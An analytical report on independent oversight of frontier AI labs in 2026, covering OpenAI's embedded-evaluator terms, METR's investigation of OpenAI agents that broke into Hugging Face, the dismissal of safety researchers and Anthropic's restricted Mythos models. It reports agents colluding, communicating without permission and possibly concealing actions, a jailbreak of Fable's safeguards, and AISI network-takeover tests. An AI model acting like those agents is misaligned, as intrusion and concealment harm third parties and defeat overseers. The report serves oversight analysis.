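Apollo's terms have a narrower rule, under which OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule would clearly stop OpenAI from deleting a finding that its monitoring is inadequate. It gives less protection to the log that proves the finding, because the log is confidential whatever it contains, and OpenAI could want it removed both to protect confidential information and to hide evidence of the problem.

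Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. Suppose it finds that OpenAI's tests detect most deception by a released model but miss most deception by a stronger internal one. Its public report could describe only the first result, and readers might assume the tests work equally well on both models. Because companies often use new models internally before releasing them, the public would lack results for the models whose dangers are least familiar. METR's published trend for Anthropic, by contrast, included benchmark scores from unreleased models.

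The third restriction bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. OpenAI has some reason to want this, since an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information. A formal attestation is also more reliable for readers than an anonymous remark, because others can hold the company accountable if the statement proves false.

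Attestation lets OpenAI choose which statements to support. If an employee told Apollo that a monitor had stopped working for two weeks, Apollo could check the claim and publish the finding if it had the monitor's logs. Without them, it would have to ask OpenAI, which could confirm the fault, deny it or decline to attest. OpenAI would lose little by attesting to reassuring remarks, so the remarks that reach the public may be more reassuring than the conversations were. Attestations can also be wrong without anyone lying, as METR learned in 2025 when Anthropic corrected its first answer about pressure on the chain of thought.

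### Rights that offset these limits

Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI declines an attestation and explain how that weakens Apollo's conclusions. It can do the same for redactions. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its findings. It can also say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully changed its conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

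OpenAI loses some credibility when Apollo makes a refusal public, so it has a reason to refuse only when the information is truly sensitive. This incentive works best when Apollo can describe the missing item precisely. Readers know what to worry about if Apollo writes "OpenAI declined to confirm whether its monitor covered all internal use", but they can't tell from "OpenAI declined two attestations" whether the missing information is serious or trivial.

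Transluce will also give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee could then learn about a problem in an internal-only model even though the public could not, and could question executives who knew that it had the full text. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so if it read an alarming report and did nothing, the public might never find out. The arrangement makes OpenAI more likely to correct a fault, but adds little to what outsiders can check.

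### How the terms compare

| Subject | The open letter | OpenAI's agreements | Anthropic's arrangements with METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as highly privileged employees | Selected models and records for each project, despite Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" | Internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment team |
| Conversations with staff | Candid and one-to-one | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff; it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else | About fifteen interviews for METR's assessment of research speed |
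| Redaction | Only for a short list of reasons, in a time-limited process | Intellectual property and other non-public information (Transluce); confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable (Apollo) | Some sensitive findings, with no veto over publication |
| Results about internal-only models | No separate exception | Transluce can't publish them | METR published a trend that included them |
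| Payment | None that depends on the findings | Transluce takes none; OpenAI pays for computing | METR took none for its assessment; Anthropic gave it free use of its models |

Of the letter's conditions, OpenAI comes closest to meeting the second. It chose four organisations with different expertise, and some of their work overlaps. Apollo and Transluce, for example, will both examine tests for bad behaviour. If they disagree, readers will learn more than they could from either one alone. OpenAI also meets part of the third condition by letting Transluce speak directly to a board committee.

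The arrangement falls furthest short on access, which Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's. The terms Transluce lists also contain no protection against retaliation. Transluce takes no payment, so OpenAI cannot punish an unwelcome report by withholding payment. But Transluce could still lose a larger assessment planned for early 2027, because the two organisations have not yet settled its details.

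Anthropic's terms with METR are better on most of these points, but Anthropic already knew METR. A new firm that needs Anthropic's approval for its report has less freedom than Transluce, which keeps editorial control over its report on OpenAI. Broad access also does not ensure that the public sees much evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

### Critics and the case for a limited pilot

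Two days after the announcement, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported objections from safety researchers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and mocked the idea of an "employee" who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

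The approval rule could matter most when an employee wants to report a problem. If someone outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they talk in any depth. A worried employee therefore couldn't discuss the problem fully with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, which helps when Apollo knows whom to ask but doesn't help an employee who wants to stay unnoticed.

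Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to back out of quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He thinks embedded auditing can work only if auditors have the same access as employees, because otherwise the company has simply hired them to do a specific job.

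Lama Ahmad replied to such criticism by saying that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. The company also said that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. The AI Evaluator Forum had already published its conditions and AEF-1, so OpenAI's point is stronger if it means that the industry hasn't agreed on a standard.

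Starting small is reasonable because every person with access to unreleased models adds some risk of theft or leaks. A short trial also lets both sides test their security, redaction and dispute procedures before the assessors see more. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot because it is voluntary and the partners are credible. But he says it does not meet Altman's pledge, and he notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning that pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. Transluce's planned follow-up gives that hope some support, though OpenAI has not committed to details.

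Narrow access is less of a problem if the conclusions are equally narrow. METR could say something useful about one training run without knowing about any others. Apollo's task is harder because a claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" covers everything the models have done inside the company. If there were ten attempts, scattered at random, and Apollo could examine a tenth of the records, it would have about a 65% chance of seeing at least one. If all ten occurred in a single project and Apollo could examine only one project in ten, its chance would be 10%. Finding no attempts would therefore do little to establish the claim.

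Apollo itself made a similar complaint. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

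Apollo had not yet published either of its two planned reports, one on what training encourages and the other on testing, internal use and detection. Transluce had no results to publish either, because its six weeks run into January. Apollo's right to discuss its working conditions first had an effect when it complained, because readers now know to ask how much of OpenAI's training and internal use Apollo's conclusions cover.

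## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators working inside a company rely on its staff to tell them which records exist and what they mean. About six weeks before OpenAI announced its agreements with outside assessors, it dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR.

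### METR's access after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Outsiders therefore could not investigate the model's behaviour without OpenAI's help.

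On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had worked together or hidden what they did. OpenAI added the last question, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The table draws on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

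| Subject | Open to METR | Closed to METR or outside its remit |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought; more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged | OpenAI's own systems, so METR had to request each dataset |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, a second model involved in the attack | The main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents during training; a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure |
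| Topics | The seven questions | How the behaviour arose in training; whether safeguards worked; OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes |

METR also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how OpenAI had assembled the datasets. The method mattered because METR's first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and such a sample contains little evidence about agents that stayed out of the attack. After METR pointed out that its data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which METR already had. METR estimated that the agents in the enlarged set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. It concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

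The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and therefore depended on the company's technology as well as its records. METR took some time to notice the model's mistakes and could not rule out that the model had lied about the behaviour of similar agents.

METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, apart from the omitted quotations and the cuts marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

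METR also disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust those conclusions more than the report's tone and emphasis, on which OpenAI had also given feedback. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes.

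### From the dismissals to OpenAI's reply

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, five weeks after METR published its report. OpenAI said in a statement that the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). According to the Journal, the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

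Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor what its models do, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

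OpenAI replied publicly the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called the conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also released an internal memo, which it said staff had received the day before the letter appeared. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations in the memo.

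### Where the accounts differ

The two sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation into how they handled information, and both say they want outside evaluators at OpenAI. Neither side disputes that Korbak's job included dealing with METR. They disagree about whether the three broke any rules and why OpenAI dismissed them.

| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
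|---|---|---|
| What was shared with METR? | Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details of what he had said wrongly, or when | No public description |
| Did the company authorise it? | Korbak tried to follow the policies in force at the time, and talking to METR was his job | The three violated clear policies, which OpenAI did not identify |
| Did company norms allow it? | Close contact with outside experts was normal, and staff were still writing the policies for this investigation | The conduct fell outside established procedures |
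| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | The stated reasons were pretexts for punishing outspokenness or work with outsiders | A pattern of misconduct, unrelated to raising safety concerns |

OpenAI could have had a clear general policy on confidential information but unclear rules for this investigation. Permission to discuss the incident with METR would not necessarily have covered everything Korbak knew about it. Deciding whether he broke a rule would require comparing his messages with the agreement and the policies in force when he sent them. METR received whatever he shared but declined to comment to NPR on the firings.

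OpenAI's public explanations also leave its view of the METR contacts unclear. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, writes that the company did not link the dismissals to METR. But OpenAI told NPR, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint.

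The other two cases involve different conduct. Balesni was working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep frontier models monitorable. Korbak and colleagues say Balesni checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior leaders supported the work. Balesni says OpenAI accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations.

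Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An accident reported that quickly would be a weak reason to fire someone, but deliberately reading an executive's private messages would be a strong one at any company. The email system's logs might show which account is closer to the truth, but no outsider is known to have examined them.

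### Staff candour and agreed limits

METR's investigation is the best evidence for the researchers' side. METR found the gaps in its first datasets partly by questioning OpenAI's researchers, and a fuller dataset led it to revise its report substantially. An evaluator who receives only prepared files may not know what else to request. If employees think one wrong answer could get them fired, they will probably also withhold information that the company would have let them share. They may do so even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because it has not told them exactly what they may share.

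The strongest defense of OpenAI is that it gave METR access voluntarily and on agreed terms, so employees who share more than those terms allow are making a decision that belongs to the company, and sometimes to third parties whose information is involved. After a hack, an internal document might describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. An employee who is sincerely concerned about safety can still misjudge what is dangerous to share. If a company cannot trust its staff to respect the limits of an evaluation, its safest response is to admit fewer evaluators or show them less.

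OpenAI may also have good reasons not to publish its evidence against the three researchers, including their privacy and the sensitivity of the information. It could still publish the general rule it says they broke. A statement such as "the technical contact may discuss the agreed transcripts but must get approval before discussing other models" would guide employees without revealing what anyone had said.

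The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or narrow evaluators' access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but its November agreements gave assessors narrower access than Altman had promised and limited what Apollo could publish from conversations with staff. OpenAI was already seeking control over publication in the talks Reuters described, so the dismissals may not have caused those limits.

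### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

In 2024, reports revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* collects the reporting and notes that OpenAI then said it would not take equity from people who declined to sign. Altman said the company had never taken any.

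Soon afterwards, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. About half the signatories were anonymous. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". That condition would have made public disclosure a last resort.

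Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 more closely resembles Korbak's. *OpenAI #8* discusses his account, in which OpenAI fired him over a memo he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI's staff therefore had at least one earlier warning that seeking outside advice could be risky, although Korbak was assigned to be METR's contact.

### What whistleblower law protects

Employers in California can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. In January 2026, SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, added protections for AI company employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Safety researchers could qualify, but the protections do not cover independent contractors or every employee who discovers a problem.

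The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who knows that a published safety claim is false may have grounds to report it.

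SB 53 also limits who can receive a protected disclosure:

- California's attorney general
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem

A developer may not punish employees for these disclosures or use a contract to prevent them. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

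SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR. Suppose an employee learns that a monitor failed for two weeks while the company publicly claimed it was working. SB 53 could protect the employee for telling the attorney general if the false claim concerned catastrophic risk, but it would not protect the employee for giving METR the monitor's logs without permission. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers and more kinds of lawbreaking, but it also protects only reports to public bodies and people inside the company. A federal trade secrets law gives people immunity for confidentially telling a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't mention evaluators either.

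SB 53 could still apply to the three researchers' dismissal if they made protected reports to their managers and can show that those reports contributed to it. Their letter describes discussions with managers and board members but makes no legal claim.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. As introduced, it covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports to Congress, federal officials and supervisors about dangers or violations of federal law involving AI. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress takes office in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even as introduced, the bill would not protect unauthorised disclosures to a private evaluator, so employees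 would still need the company's permission to speak to one.

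## Limited releases and the US export-control order of June 2026

Most outside researchers depend on being able to use AI companies' models, and in 2026 many could not use the most capable ones. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off that model's successors for everyone.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

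Anthropic announced the model on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

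Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find software flaws, and an attacker may need only one that nobody has patched. AWS explained in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that the limited release would let the owners of widely used software strengthen it before such models spread. This is a good but temporary reason for secrecy, because defenders' head start shrinks once other companies offer similar abilities. By June, Anthropic was pointing out that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 could find some of the same kinds of flaws.

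*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the public model card ran to 244 pages and was Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling commercially. But readers outside the programme could not repeat any of the tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did have access, and it published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one set of exercises, a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

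Three successes in only ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's network also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. In May, AISI tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this version took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation, that the earlier version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10.

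AISI's results support Anthropic's reason for caution, since they show the model could attack weak networks by itself. They don't test the claim about thousands of unknown flaws in real software. Outsiders could check part of that claim without using the model.

### What the public ledger of flaws shows

Anthropic reports some of the flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and publishes running totals. The table shows the counts Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard for 2 November and who outside the company could check each one.

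| Stage | Findings | Who outside Anthropic could check |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 | Nobody, for most of them |
| Reviewed by security firms | 6,376 | Six firms that Anthropic engaged |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The maintainers of 680 projects, each for their own software |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 | Anyone, where the details are public |
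| Marked as fixed in the public ledger | 217 | Anyone |

The security company VulnCheck has followed the programme since April. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity said the number of fixes looked like "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries: 217 fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

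The fix rate depends heavily on which counts are used. Dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, but this mostly measures Anthropic's backlog, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Dividing by the 5,087 reported findings gives about 4%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic counts 629 patches, which would make the rate about 12%. VulnCheck's own research also suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity searched public vulnerability records and software changes and traced 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger listed as fixed.

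Garrity's figures cast more doubt on Anthropic's claims about severity. At launch, Anthropic reported thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. If maintainers would also rate about half of the 6,009 confirmed flaws that highly, about 3,000 would be serious, so "thousands" could still be right. But the 6,009 include flaws found long after April and flaws that other people had already reported.

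Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% also covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed, and it counts real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity doubts the rate partly because Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic now sends many reports to maintainers without a firm's review, so Stenberg's finding doesn't directly contradict the rate, but it does suggest that nobody should apply the rate to unreviewed candidates. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that a shortage of people to validate findings was holding it back.

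Garrity also notes that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 flaws. That is weak evidence that the model was harmless, since the programme was meant to get flaws patched before attackers found them. Both companies also have commercial interests, since Anthropic benefits if people think its model is uniquely powerful and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

Anthropic does let outsiders check whether it has changed entries in the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry starts as a hash, a short code computed from the full description of a flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and see whether it matches. A match shows that Anthropic has not rewritten the finding or its severity rating since posting the hash. It doesn't show that the flaw was real. It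 also doesn't show when Claude found the flaw, because the dates come from Anthropic's own records and the company updates the ledger in large batches.

This method suits software flaws because a description of a flaw is usually much less dangerous once people have installed the patch. A recipe for a pathogen would be just as dangerous a year later, so a company could commit to it the same way but could never reveal it.

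Cornelißen notes that the ledger does not cover flaws that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners find in their own products with Mythos Preview and quietly fix. Outsiders also can't tell from the ledger whether the model was much better than others. They could partly test this, because Anthropic's published descriptions identify the software version in which Claude found each flaw. A researcher could run a public model on the same version and see whether it finds the flaw too, provided the model hasn't already learned the answer from the published description.

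### The order of 12 June

Anthropic later released two successors, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for the general public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

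The dispute was over a jailbreak. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way round Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

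Outsiders could not settle this by testing Fable, because the order had made it unavailable. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had tested the model for thousands of hours before launch, and that none of them had found a "universal" jailbreak that opened up a wide range of its hacking abilities. But a narrower technique could still exist and do harm, so the testing didn't show which side was right.

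Commerce eased the order on 26 June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that Mythos 5 became available again to approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Commerce withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

### How using a model could count as an export

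Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the order's legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Commerce relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country, except lawful permanent residents of the United States.

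Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an American engineer who shows a British colleague in California the design of a controlled machine may need the same licence as for sending the design to Britain.

Whether the rule covers AI models depends on what the foreign person receives:

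- An employee who can open the file of weights has the technology itself, so this is probably a release.
- A customer who types a question receives only an answer. The weights stay on the company's servers, and Commerce has said in the past that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.
- An answer might itself be controlled if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but it would justify blocking certain answers more easily than blocking a whole model.

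The government could reply that a foreign company can use a model's answers to train an imitation. According to Harvard Law Review, this is probably not enough, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rule doesn't treat showing someone the program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

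SC Magazine UK reports that the legal start-up Legion sued on 23 June, after its developers in Canada lost access. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later but kept its interpretation. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announcing that companies no longer needed a licence for the two models, "including deemed export".

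Under the rule, a foreign tester who only sends questions to the model has a good argument that nobody has exported anything. That argument is much weaker if the tester examines the weights or reads documents about how the company trained the model. The kinds of access that let evaluators establish the most are therefore the easiest for the government to restrict by nationality.

### Foreign and academic evaluators

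The order did not distinguish between customers and researchers. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the ban covered foreign staff at American companies and people defending the networks of international partners. American academics also lost access to Fable, because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The easing of 26 June helped only people at organisations on the approved list. Anthropic's statement mentions no exception for AISI, though it is unclear whether the institute lost any separate access it had during those weeks.

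Anthropic launched a later model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had declined to give AISI the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations received it. The export controls can't have required this, because they had ended two months earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still had no access to the model.

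The government may still have influenced the decision. By September it had an unpublished framework for testing new models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether that framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether AISI didn't get the model because of an official rule, informal pressure or Anthropic's own choice.

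### The unpublished testing framework

President Trump ordered the framework on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce letter. His executive order tells national security officials to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before release.

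The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies could hardly treat the process as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The wider launch came only after the administration approved it in July.

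Officials finished the framework in early August and described it to selected companies in private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that companies that were not invited did not know what it contained. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the 30-day review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

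If the limit on employees also applied to embedded evaluators, they would lose access to the model in the weeks when their findings could still change the release. In October, Conner was still asking which models the framework covered and who had a copy. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### What the testing bodies publish

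AISI's report on Mythos Preview shows how much a government tester can publish without helping attackers. It gives success rates, the number of attempts, the computing budget and how the simulations were easier than real networks, but not the solutions to its tests. AISI has also publicly revised its estimates. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then said that the newest models had substantially exceeded even that trend.

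The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has published detailed results before. In 2024, under its earlier name, it reported jointly with AISI on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Commerce included no comparable results with its June letter to Anthropic, and according to the company, the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

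The British and American institutes have both moved closer to how security services work. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and that the American one now has a mandate focused on national security. It contrasts the language of security with the debate, disclosure and oversight people expect in ordinary politics. If the tests and thresholds are classified, officials may be unable to publish a model's results even if they want to.

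### The case for secrecy

The government had serious reasons to act quickly and say little. AISI had shown that Mythos Preview could take over a weak network by itself, and Fable made a model of that family available to hundreds of millions of people, with safeguards that Anthropic admitted were imperfect. A working jailbreak can spread online within hours, while an ordinary regulation takes months to write. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's approach, quotes officials who worry that military intelligence services in China or Russia could use the models. Losing a product for nineteen days does serious harm to a company and its customers, but they can recover from it, and a country may not recover so easily from an attack on its power grid.

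Secrecy about the tests is also reasonable. Details of a model's failures could help adversaries, and a developer that knew the threshold for a covered model could train a model to score just below it. A Semafor columnist instead defends the secrecy by arguing that the government isn't hiding much, because nobody has yet worked out how to evaluate these models properly.

Even critics accept much of this. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* concedes that it is reasonable in principle for governments to review such models before release, and the Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. They object to secrecy about the process, such as who decides, how long it takes, how the government chooses trusted partners and how a company can appeal. Companies need this information to comply, and an adversary would gain little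 from it. Semafor reports concern in the industry that firms that were not in the briefings may not volunteer for reviews they know little about.

### Who checks the government

The Commerce Department also made safety claims in June, in effect saying that foreign access to the models was too dangerous and, eighteen days later, that it no longer was. Lutnick's announcement referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Without that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had fixed a serious problem or the original concern had been exaggerated. They would have more reason to trust the next order in the first case and less in the second.

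Doubts about the government's motives were another reason to want an independent check. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over contract terms, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own models as so dangerous. The government could have been right about the models even if it held a grudge against the company, so independent evidence would have been valuable to both sides.

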